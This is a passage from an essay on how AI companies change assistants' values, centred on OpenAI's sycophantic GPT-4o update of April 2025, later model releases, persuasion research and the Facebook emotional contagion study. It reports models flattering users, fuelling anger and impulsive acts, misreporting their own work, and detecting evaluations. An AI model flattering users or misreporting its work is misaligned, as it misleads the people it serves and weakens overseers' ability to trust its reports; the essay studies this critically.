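Alexander raises the harder case of connected problems, where solving one makes another better or worse. He thinks Popper offers a false choice between fixing problems one at a time and rebuilding everything, and that reformers can sensibly tackle a set of related problems together, as Franklin Roosevelt did in the New Deal and Attlee did in Britain. Alexander pictures possible policies as a landscape in which height is how well a society is doing. A reformer who only steps uphill will stop at the top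 of the nearest hill, even if there is a mountain across the valley.

Popper's position is broader than this, because he allowed for constitutional reform. The landscape comparison also makes the choice look easier than it is, since reformers usually can't see where the higher peaks are. Alexander agrees that lack of knowledge is the greatest practical problem for Utopian planners, and a reformer who makes things worse at first needs some reason to expect them to end up better. But he is right that things sometimes have to get worse first. If a company makes its assistant less flattering, users' ratings may fall for a month or two before people learn to value honest criticism. A company that judged every step by that week's ratings would abandon the change too early.

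This is a good reason for longer trials, and sometimes for changing several defaults together, but it is much less of a reason to give the changes to everyone, since a company could wait out the bad months with a limited group. The exceptions are defaults that, like driving on the right, depend on everyone following them. Suppose assistants began labeling the emails they write for people. If only one assistant in a hundred did so, recipients could infer almost nothing from a missing label, so a small trial could not show how useful the rule would be if every assistant followed it. Few moral defaults seem to be like this. The effect of flattering a man about his café, for example, doesn't depend much on what other assistants tell other people.

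### Whether iterative deployment is piecemeal

OpenAI's doctrine, iterative deployment, sounds a lot like Popper's. It means releasing a series of systems, watching how people use them and applying the lessons to the next one. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), the company said that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening and adapt. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), it said that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI takes the same approach to its written values. Naftiko's *OpenAI Model Spec*, which reproduces the company's wording, says that OpenAI will continuously update the document using "lessons from serving users across the world". Anthropic likewise expects to keep revising its constitution for Claude.

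These companies expect to make mistakes, which is the attitude Popper wanted, and they publish documents that outsiders can criticize. But frequent revision doesn't make a method piecemeal. Popper thought holistic planners would revise constantly too, because sweeping changes have so many unexpected effects that they end up improvising repairs. He called this "unplanned planning". He wanted piecemeal reformers to be cautious before a reform and ready to find out that it had failed.

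Even genuine piecemeal reform can turn out badly if the feedback is poor. An Econlib article gives the example of American health care, citing a book in which Amy Finkelstein and Liran Einav argue that decades of separate fixes produced a system that needs a complete reboot. Each reform solved one problem and created others that needed further reforms. The article distinguishes "kind" learning environments, where feedback is quick and accurate, from "wicked" ones, where it may be late, missing or misleading. An AI company gets quick, accurate feedback about crashes, but slow changes in how people handle disagreement are a wicked problem, and the quickest feedback, such as whether users liked an answer, may be misleading.

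A bad measure can do damage even when people respond to it diligently. Soviet planners rated factories more highly for using more raw material. As Alexander recounts, workers made chandeliers so heavy that they might tear loose from the ceiling. A company that judges its assistant by how often people come back may get a similar result.

Iterative deployment also differs from a bounded experiment in that it introduces capabilities gradually but need not limit how many people each release reaches. OpenAI argues that society needs time to get used to more capable systems. This is a reasonable argument for releasing a weaker model before a stronger one, but not for giving each new set of moral defaults to a billion people in the same week. Collingridge warned that a technology can also become harder to correct once society has adapted to it.

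A value change would be piecemeal in Popper's sense only if the company wrote down beforehand what it expected the change to do and what result would make it withdraw the change, and avoided altering too many other things at the same time. In these general statements, companies promise to learn but don't commit to taking these steps for particular changes, so they can decide afterwards what they have learned.

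AI companies can't silence their critics as Popper's planners could, so users complain and journalists report it. But the companies hold most of the evidence, and outsiders may have little more than screenshots. When a government introduces a bad tax, official statistics help people see the damage, and voters can remove the government. Users who dislike an assistant's new default can at least switch to another assistant. A father whose daughter stopped speaking to him on her assistant's advice can't make that switch for her, and he may never learn that the default had changed.

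## How companies test changes in model behavior: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people too much. The update had passed the company's tests, including a trial with real users, who liked it. OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how an update normally gets from training to release and how this one got through.

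### From post-training to release

OpenAI had put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and had since released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. For these updates, staff often tested many small changes to the training separately and then combined them in a single model. The process went roughly like this:

1. In post-training, OpenAI combined several reward signals, such as whether answers were correct, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users liked them.
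2. Staff ran offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions and no live users, to check things like math, coding and personality.
3. Experienced staff spent time talking to the model to see whether anything seemed wrong. OpenAI calls these "vibe checks".
4. Staff ran safety evaluations, which could block a release but mostly dealt with people trying to misuse the model. Tests for deception and invented facts mainly tracked progress and didn't block a launch directly.
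5. A small number of users got the model in an A/B test.
6. If the results looked good, OpenAI released the model to everyone.

In the A/B test, OpenAI looked at totals and averages for thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which answer people preferred when ChatGPT showed them two side by side, and how they used the app. OpenAI did not say it had decided in advance what result would make it withdraw a change in the model's values, although the safety evaluations come close to this for some dangerous answers.

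### Why the flattering version won

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers made many versions of the April update with slightly different training and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. In an A/B test, users preferred the answers of a version that staff came to call HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

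The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised people extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, although some experts felt the model was slightly off. Both accounts could be true if the team's discussion happened outside formal testing, but OpenAI's version makes the warning sound weaker. The company released HH because users had liked it. Its release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec discouraged sycophancy and its rival Anthropic had developed such an evaluation in 2022.

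OpenAI said that several changes that had each looked good alone might have combined badly. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

As an invented example, suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 7 out of 10 and a flattering answer 5, while the click signal scores them 4 and 8. If the main signal counts for 80 percent, the candid answer wins by 6.4 to 5.6. If it counts for only half, the flattering answer wins by 6.5 to 5.5, and further training pushes the model toward flattery, even if the people who changed the weighting only wanted to listen to users more.

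OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o on feedback similar to these clicks. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, report that ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and that OpenAI used their choices in training. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, the developer Willison (2025) was surprised that the company had apparently not trained on the clicks themselves before, since it had collected them for a couple of years.

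Early versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI trained heavily in this way were not much better at science or reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where people choose between two models' answers. Some staff warned that relying too much on such feedback could make the model unsafe. The April update went further with a method that had already been very good at attracting users.

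This also made the A/B test a weak check, because OpenAI was testing whether users liked a model it had trained partly to please them. Since the company was comparing HH with several other versions, it was also likely to pick the one that pleased users most, even if that version flattered them more and gave no better advice.

### The release and the rollback

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI expected the change to be fairly subtle and made no proper announcement, though Altman posted on X that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". Users complained right away. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged more serious problems, including that the model fueled people's anger and urged them to act impulsively.

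OpenAI monitored the new version for two days. Late on Sunday, April 27, it changed the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each of them opened the app on only one day that week, with visits spread evenly across the days, and nearly all chose the default model, roughly 200 million people would have used the new version between Friday and Sunday.

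The public immediately noticed the flattery that the A/B test had missed, probably because people could compare notes. Someone whose assistant calls his idea brilliant may believe it, but he is more likely to recognize flattery when he sees strangers posting the same praise for an idea like soggy cereal. But a few hundred volunteers could have compared notes too, so OpenAI didn't need to release the update to everyone to find the problem.

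GG, the version OpenAI restored, dated from late March and was sycophantic too. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot annoying. As Hill and Valentino-DeVries explain, OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in math, science and coding. If the control group in the A/B test used GG, as seems likely, the test could show only how HH differed from GG, not whether GG was an acceptable standard.

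Signs of trouble had appeared before the April release. In March, Altman and other leaders received strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. At that time, the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

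### Preferring an answer and benefiting from it

In its first statement, OpenAI blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback, and said that with so many users in every culture, "a single default can't capture every preference". The first point is right, but the second misses what was wrong with HH, because the people who enjoyed its flattery most were probably in the greatest danger from it.

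Suppose ChatGPT shows a candid reply and a flattering one side by side to the man who wants to put his redundancy pay into a café. He may well choose the flattering one, click thumbs-up and come back the next day to talk about the menu. The flattering reply would then win on all three of OpenAI's measures, and none of them would include the loss if he lost his savings a year later.

Dewey's distinction between liking something and judging it valuable applies here. A thumbs-up clicked a few seconds after reading an answer is like the child's shout of joy at an ice cream, because the user hasn't acted on the answer yet. OpenAI would get better evidence by asking the man again after he had opened the café or decided not to.

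Preferences are still worth measuring. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Someone who asks how to put the chain back on a bicycle soon knows whether the answer worked, so their rating is good evidence. Ratings are less reliable when people can't yet tell whether an answer is right, or when they like it for unrelated reasons. Both are common in moral and personal advice. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* warns that a model trained on people's judgments may learn to exploit their quirks instead of giving better answers.

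OpenAI says it pays attention to whether people return to ChatGPT because this shows that it is useful enough to come back to. That is often true, but people also go back to things that are bad for them. In a study that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, since lonely people may use ChatGPT more, but it does make daily return a poor measure of benefit.

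OpenAI made a choice on its users' behalf when it counted their immediate clicks and not, say, their regrets a month later. Some people will fairly object that a company shouldn't decide what is good for its users, but asking users later would leave that judgment with them. It would still leave out people who don't use ChatGPT, such as the father whose daughter cut him off.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

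In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was its testers' impressions. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and check more thoroughly whether models followed the Model Spec. In some cases, it would let interested users try a version before launch in an opt-in "alpha" phase. It would also announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

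OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to be less sycophantic. In the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the model, the company said it had scored how sycophantic the model's answers were and used the score as a reward in training. On an offline evaluation where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent among paying users.

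These A/B tests improved on the one in April because OpenAI counted flattering answers as well as measuring what users liked. Part of the drop in flattery might come from the model learning what the scoring system detects, and the drop doesn't show that users made better decisions. But if OpenAI had measured sycophancy this way in April, it would probably have caught HH's sycophancy.

OpenAI then worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. In October 2025 it reported 65 to 80 percent fewer responses that fell short of its desired behavior, and it published evaluations comparing the new default model with the August version.

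Some users disliked GPT-5's cooler manner, and a few were deeply attached to GPT-4o. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had scheduled GPT-4o for retirement in February 2026. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 percent by year's end. In December, Altman called for "better use of user signals", the kind of feedback that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.

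Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* took this to mean that the company was willing to boost engagement even if the model became more sycophantic. That seems too harsh. Schechner and colleagues report that Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of such feedback, and OpenAI told them that it had kept the feedback from having too much influence in training. Even so, the company was again asking staff to raise a number that a flattering model tends to raise.

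In August 2026, OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users an updated model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had done significantly worse than its predecessor on self-harm in long simulated conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) says that the company had seen no increase in undesirable responses on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance during "online experimentation", and that it would investigate why the results differed and keep monitoring after launch.

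As in April 2025, OpenAI gave more weight to good results from live users than to a warning from another kind of test, but this time it also counted harmful responses, not just approval. Both results could be accurate, because the simulated conversations were deliberately difficult. But long conversations about self-harm are presumably rare, and a small live test might include too few of them to reveal an increase in harmful responses.

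In October, free users began getting GPT-6 Luna. It scored 0.734 on a test of whether models avoid fostering emotional dependence in teenagers, down from 0.927 for the model it replaced, according to 华尔街见闻's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. The test uses hard cases, so the score doesn't mean a quarter of teenagers' conversations go wrong. OpenAI has broadened its testing a good deal since 2025, and its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has sections on mental health and on deceiving users. But it released Luna despite this large drop on emotional reliance, one of the dangers it named after the April update.

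OpenAI did cancel another model over its behavior. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company dropped a planned October release because the model had become worse at telling users honestly what it had done and at asking permission before going ahead with tasks. The model had also become less lazy, so OpenAI gave up an improvement by canceling it.

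This is what OpenAI had promised to do about deception. But people generally dislike a model that misleads them about its own work, so keeping the promise didn't require going against users' preferences. It would be harder to keep if OpenAI had to hold back a version that users love, as they loved HH in the A/B test.

### What companies disclose about live tests

Tests on live users may become more important as models get better at detecting artificial tests. According to 华尔街见闻, OpenAI acknowledged in its October 2026 safety report that its models increasingly detect when they are being evaluated, which makes it less certain that the results reflect their real behavior.

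Yet OpenAI has published little about how it runs its live tests. Neither the 2025 post-mortem nor the August 2026 safety report states how many users took part, how long the test lasted or whether those users knew about it. A test on one percent of 500 million users would include 5 million people. If a new default seriously harmed one in 100,000 of them, the 50 or so people harmed would be far too few to change the average rating, and some of them might have clicked thumbs-up.

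OpenAI also left a sycophancy score out of the August 2026 report, so outsiders can't use it to check whether the gains announced with GPT-5 have lasted. The company may well still measure sycophancy internally, since *Egy korszak véget ér*, an article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, reported in October 2026 that OpenAI was putting more emphasis on having ChatGPT contradict users when they are wrong.

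In *GPT-5.6*, the commentator thezvi finds a lot in Anthropic's system cards that is missing from OpenAI's. A fuller card helps outsiders judge a model, but it may not tell them how the company experiments on users. Google and OpenAI compete on LM Arena, where Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models in November 2025, so both have the same reason to train for answers that people prefer at first reading. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, notes that apart from a few reports by OpenAI and Anthropic, little is known about how chatbots behave with hundreds of millions of people.

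OpenAI is more willing to go slowly when a model has dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company required the model to pass alignment evaluations and restricted its use for an initial period before staff could widely use it as a coding agent. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the public release in September started with businesses so that they could fix security weaknesses. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default models much faster the following month. Paying users began getting GPT-6 Sol on October 7, and free users GPT-6 Luna the next day.

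## What can and cannot be undone after a release

OpenAI needed about 24 hours to roll back its flattering update in April 2025. If a man had signed a lease that weekend after ChatGPT called his café plan inspiring, the rollback would have given him a more candid assistant on Tuesday, but it would not have returned his deposit. People who call a release reversible may mean that the company can restore the earlier model, that users can return to their earlier beliefs, habits and relationships, or that somebody can compensate users for harm that cannot be undone.

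### The model, the people and the damage

A company that has kept a copy of an earlier model can easily restore it, but it can't reverse what people have done on the newer model's advice. Suppose an assistant advises a nineteen-year-old to stop speaking to her father, and she does. If the company withdraws the default behind that advice a year later, the next person who asks will get better advice, but she and her father will already have lost that year. She can still call him, but only if she changes her own mind.

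Compensation works best for losses of money, and no payment makes up for a death. A company could repay the man's deposit, but he would have to show that the assistant's reply caused him to sign, and he may not know that the assistant's default had changed that week. The father would have an even harder case to make, since he never used the assistant.

After a universal release, a company can usually restore the old model, but it often can't reverse the release's effects on people. This also affects how much the company can learn from its mistakes, because users who go back to the old version are no longer the same as they were before the release.

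### The control dilemma

Collingridge's control dilemma is that people learn a technology's effects only once it has become entrenched. With a power station, much of what becomes hard to change is physical, such as the concrete and cables. A model's values remain technically easy to change, but users adapt to them, as do any clinics and schools that build their routines around how the assistant behaves. This adaptation can make the choice of values very hard to reverse, a state called lock-in.

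Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, counts 641 days between GPT-4o's launch in May 2024 and its retirement from ChatGPT, including 451 as the default model. At launch, nobody could have known how attached people would become to it. By August 2025, OpenAI knew enough to present lower emotional reliance as an improvement in GPT-5, but many people had already built habits around GPT-4o.

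According to van de Poel, Collingridge recommended small steps and flexible decisions, and blamed several expensive technical failures on their absence. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that trying to prevent every risk in advance can leave people less able to cope with surprises. To stay flexible, an AI company has to be able to switch models and also limit how many people adapt to a new default before anyone knows how it affects them.

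### How long AI persuasion lasts

Rolling back the model would eventually restore people's opinions too if the model's influence on them wore off. Few researchers have checked whether it does. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that nearly all experiments measure opinions immediately after the conversation.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports experiments in which UK adults talked for about nine minutes with a model that argued for a political position. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's immediate effect on their views remained. In an American study of more than 2,300 people, supporters of Kamala Harris who spent about six minutes with a pro-Trump chatbot moved almost four points toward him on a 100-point scale, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The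 commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* reports that about a third of that study's effect lasted a month.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters. Five to ten months later, they asked 2,782 of the participants for their opinions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

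If a slanted model were rolled back after four days, its users would probably keep little of the slant a year later. But the effect doesn't seem to fade at a steady rate. In the earlier UK study, it lost 60 percent in the first month. At that rate, only about one ten-thousandth would remain after ten months, far less than the seventh found in the other experiment. The comparison is rough because the experiments differed, but it suggests that a small part of the change lasts much longer than the rest.

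The participants also had only one or a few of these conversations, whereas a regular user may encounter a model's defaults every day. Hackenburg and colleagues think the real-world consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI. Small lasting effects might add up over hundreds of conversations, or they might soon stop growing. But the researchers had told these models to persuade people, and an ordinary default would probably have a weaker effect in any one conversation.

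Changes in moral judgments may last longer than changes in political opinions, although the evidence is thin. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. A chatbot then argued for leniency if someone had judged an act harshly, and for strictness if they had judged it mildly. On a nine-point scale, the average harsh rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and to 6.8 two weeks later. The average mild rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7.

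Some of the change in ratings may have happened without the chatbot, because it always pushed people toward the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift there anyway when people answer a second time. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out. But the average rating in their comparison condition started close to the middle, so its stability doesn't settle the matter. The sample was also small, and the finding needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

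Even if an opinion fades completely, the effects of acting on it may remain. In another of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, people who had talked with an AI fundraiser gave Save the Children about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than people who had chatted about a neutral topic. Four and a half months later, the conversation had no detectable effect on whether people chose to donate again, but the charity had already received the money. The daughter could lose her conviction within a year and still not know how to approach her father.

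### Attachment to a model

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. People protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and one student told Altman that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option within days, then retired it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English-language posts from the first protest. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for things like creative work. Wu used a language model to sort 61,846 posts made through the end of March 2026. Among those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, and 28 percent said nothing else was equivalent. The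 posts Lai analyzed came from only 381 accounts and those Wu analyzed from 6,270, and all used the campaign's hashtag, so the percentages describe campaigners rather than typical users.

When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's retirement, it said that only 0.1 percent of users were still choosing the model each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that could be several hundred thousand people. The figure may also understate how many people liked GPT-4o, because users had to select it, and from September 2025 ChatGPT could move a sensitive conversation to another model even if the user had chosen GPT-4o.

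OpenAI was trying to correct some of the same traits that people missed in GPT-4o. Someone who relied on the model's warmth every night might be miserable without it, even if keeping it would have left them worse off in the long run. Because OpenAI left a harmful default in place for 451 days, some people had come to rely on it and could be hurt when the company fixed it.

Chinese users had a similar experience in the summer of 2026. 姜 (2026) reports in *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* that on July 15, when new rules took effect, at least two large platforms removed the humanlike companions users had designed. The rules forbid services to pander to users excessively or encourage emotional dependence in ways that damage their real relationships. Some users exported years of conversations to rebuild their companions elsewhere. A woman who ran a hotpot restaurant and used to talk to her companion after closing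 was among those who thought a companion rebuilt from the data would not be the same.

Neither case shows that the correction was wrong. A company or regulator that lets people's attachment prevent any change would reward the models that create the most dependence. But attachment is a strong reason to look for harmful defaults early, and to give people more than two weeks' notice when a model has to be retired. This attachment isn't limited to GPT-4o. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) describes users mourning another model in November 2026 and complaining that its replacement was worse.

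### How a model's values reach its successors

A model can influence its successors through the tastes of the people who used it. OpenAI says that feedback from people who had got used to GPT-4o's manner and wanted the model back "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality. This isn't necessarily bad, since an assistant can be warm without being flattering, and OpenAI made some of the warmth a setting that users could adjust. A model's answers can also enter later training data more directly, when people post them online.

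Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that such feedback loops could leave a whole population with a false belief. They use "lock-in" more narrowly, for a set of beliefs that dominates and persists while the alternatives dwindle or disappear. In their mathematical model, one AI and a group of people try to estimate an unknown number, such as the share of new cafés that fail.

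1. Each person keeps collecting imperfect evidence of her own.
2. The AI combines everybody's current beliefs and tells them the result.
3. Each person treats this as independent evidence, although it already includes what she told the AI. She therefore counts her own evidence twice and becomes too confident.
4. The AI learns from these more confident beliefs and passes them on again.

Let N be the number of participants including the AI, λ₁ the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. The loop amplifies itself if

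(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

At or below this threshold, the group converges on the truth. Above it, the group is certain to settle on a false value, even as new evidence arrives, because the recycled confidence grows faster than the evidence. With 100 people and one AI, weights only slightly above 0.1 are enough to cause this.

Under the formula, an assistant with a billion users would not necessarily cause lock-in. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each member of a group less weight as the group grows. If the AI gave everyone's combined opinion the weight of a single person's, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), and the loop would amplify itself only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. The model also leaves out fact-checking and conversations between people, both of which could break the loop.

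Qiu and colleagues then simulated the process with 100 agents, each played by a small language model, which repeatedly consulted an AI authority that knew the group's opinions. On all four topics, the agents ended up near one extreme. This shows the mechanism can work, but the researchers had told the agents how much to trust the authority, and real people may be more stubborn.

One study measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in what users wrote in 837,989 real conversations with ChatGPT models over one year. This variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward when each of three new versions arrived. When the study followed the most active users individually, all six of its measures pointed to less variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

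The researchers say they don't know why the drops occurred. People may have used the new versions for different tasks, and they can write about fewer subjects without holding fewer opinions. The results are a good reason for AI companies to run randomized tests, as Qiu and colleagues suggest, but weak evidence that lock-in has begun.

### A change too slow to notice

A company that rolls back a model must also choose which earlier version to restore. Suppose an assistant recommends apologizing in 20 out of 100 quarrels, and each update raises the number by two. After twenty updates it recommends an apology in 60, though nobody would have noticed any single change. Undoing the latest update would only lower the number to 58. If the company restores the oldest version instead, couples who have got used to frequent apologies may find its advice cold.

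Users probably wouldn't report a problem. In Teng and colleagues' experiment, participants found the persuasive chatbot and the neutral one about equally likable and convincing. The researchers concluded that people hadn't noticed the influence, which goes a little too far, since someone can notice an argument and still like the chatbot that made it. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no connection between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether people felt it had lied or made things up. Neither experiment tested slow change, but if people can miss influence or falsehoods within one conversation, they will probably miss a small shift spread over two years.

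Outsiders need old versions of a model to detect such a shift, and they can't always get them. OpenAI changed GPT-4o repeatedly under the same name. Wu notes that the last dated version OpenAI gave developers is from November 2024, and that it never gave them one for the later GPT-4o used in ChatGPT.

### Laws, schoolbooks and television

An AI company could reply that other institutions also shape values irreversibly, and correct their mistakes more slowly. Adults who were taught from bad schoolbooks can't repeat their childhood with better ones. The United States enforced Prohibition from January 1920 until its repeal in December 1933, while a company can change a bad default for every user in a day. People also influence each other without AI. Hackenburg and colleagues cite field experiments in which professional canvassers durably changed people's political attitudes.

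A rule against every irreversible influence on values would forbid schools, which is a good reason to reject it. Central control also makes it easier for a company to fix an AI system once it knows what is wrong. A school with a bad textbook may have to use it for years because it can't afford another.

A company can correct only the mistakes it finds, and mistakes in laws and textbooks are easier to find than mistakes in an AI system's values. The text of a law or textbook is public and the same for everyone, and a teacher who thinks a chapter is wrong can tell the class. An assistant gives different advice in each conversation, and usually only one person sees it. Textbooks also reach pupils gradually, so a school may notice a problem while teaching the first class and fix it before the next one starts. A universal release can reach everyone before there are any long-term results.

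Quick correction makes up for quick spread when the harm is obvious within days, as with the crude flattery of April 2025. If the harm takes a year to appear, a slow rollout protects people better. The central control that allows quick correction also lets the company spread its next mistake just as quickly.

### Keeping old models

Companies can at least make sure that they are able to go back to an earlier model. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It called this a small, low-cost step. Keeping the models available to users costs more, because the expense grows roughly in proportion to the number of models. Anthropic made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but left available to paying users, as described in *An update on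 our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It did not promise to do the same for other models.

OpenAI has given organizations and developers more time with GPT-4o than individual users. Business and education customers could use it in their customized assistants until April 3, 2026, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, while old conversations moved to newer models by default. Developers will lose the last dated text versions of GPT-4o on January 14, 2027. OpenAI gave them three months' notice, although its stated policy is to give at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less.

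Some GPT-4o supporters want OpenAI to publish the model's weights. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) describes an October proposal to release them as an archive, without the training data or methods. Once others had downloaded the weights, nobody could recall every copy, so OpenAI could no longer take GPT-4o away from the people who love it or from anyone it was harming.

Old models are probably most useful for comparing versions released years apart, which might reveal a slow change that users missed. A company only needs to give outside researchers access for these comparisons, so it doesn't have to keep offering a flattering model to lonely people.

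None of this helps the man with the café. After a rollback, the company could write to everyone who had used the withdrawn version, explain that its praise had been unreliable, and suggest that they ask again about any important decision. Someone planning to sign a lease the following week might reconsider. The message would be too late for anyone who had already signed, and the father would never receive it.

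## The Facebook emotional contagion study and later undisclosed experiments

OpenAI has published little about its live tests on ChatGPT users. Facebook published much more about an experiment it ran in January 2012, when it altered what 689,003 people saw to learn whether emotions spread through a social network. The experiment was brief and had control groups, but the results caused an outcry when they appeared in June 2014.

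### How Facebook changed the feeds

A Facebook user's friends usually post more than she can read, so a ranking algorithm selects the posts in her News Feed, the site's main page. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes two parallel experiments on people who used Facebook in English. Adam Kramer worked at Facebook, and his co-authors were from Cornell University.

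From January 11 to 18, one group saw fewer posts containing positive words, and another saw fewer containing negative words. Each time a user loaded her feed, Facebook had a set chance of hiding each post of that kind, between 10 and 90 percent depending on the user. She could still find a hidden post on her friend's page, and it might appear the next time she loaded her feed.

Withholding posts changes a feed whatever they are about, so each group had its own control group, which lost posts chosen without regard to emotion. Positive words appeared in 46.8 percent of posts, so a user with a 10 percent chance of missing each positive post lost about 4.7 percent of her feed. A matching control user lost the same share at random.

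Software then counted the emotional words in what people wrote that week. The table compares each group with its controls. The changes in positive and negative words are in percentage points of all the words people wrote.

| Posts withheld | Positive words | Negative words | Total words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Down 0.1 (d = 0.02) | Up 0.04 (d = 0.001) | 3.3 percent fewer |
| Negative | Up 0.06 (d = 0.008) | Down 0.07 (d = 0.02) | 0.3 percent fewer |

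The figure in brackets is Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. These effects are tiny. The average participant wrote about 200 words that week, so withholding positive posts led to roughly one fewer positive word for every five people. Kramer and colleagues argued that small effects can add up on such a large network. By their estimate, even the smallest effect in the table would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013.

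### What word counts can show

Meyer (2014), in *Everything We Know About Facebook’s Secret Mood-Manipulation Experiment*, reports a criticism by John Grohol, the founder of a psychology website. Grohol thought the software suited novels and essays better than short posts, since it would find a positive word in "I am not happy." But such mistakes were probably about as common in the control groups, so they more likely blurred the differences than created them.

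Inferring moods from words is harder. A woman who sees less good news may write "congratulations" less often because she has fewer people to congratulate. Kramer and colleagues argued that copying couldn't be the whole explanation, because people who saw fewer negative posts also wrote more positive words. But people may also adjust what they post to suit the tone of their feed. Someone might hold back a cheerful holiday photo when her feed looks gloomy and post it when the feed looks brighter, while feeling the same on both days.

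The experiment shows only that changing people's feeds has a small effect on the words they write. Nobody asked the participants how they felt. Earlier research had found that these word counts correlate with how people say they feel, so the emotional interpretation may be right. Kramer later said that the impact on participants had been the minimum that statistics could detect, but that was an average change in vocabulary, and a few people could still have had a much worse week.

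### Consent, mood and the right to refuse

Kramer and colleagues wrote that all users had given informed consent by agreeing to Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. Meyer reports that the policy in force in January 2012 did not contain the word "research", which Facebook added that May. A user who had read the whole policy would not have learned that Facebook might hide her friends' positive posts to study her reaction.

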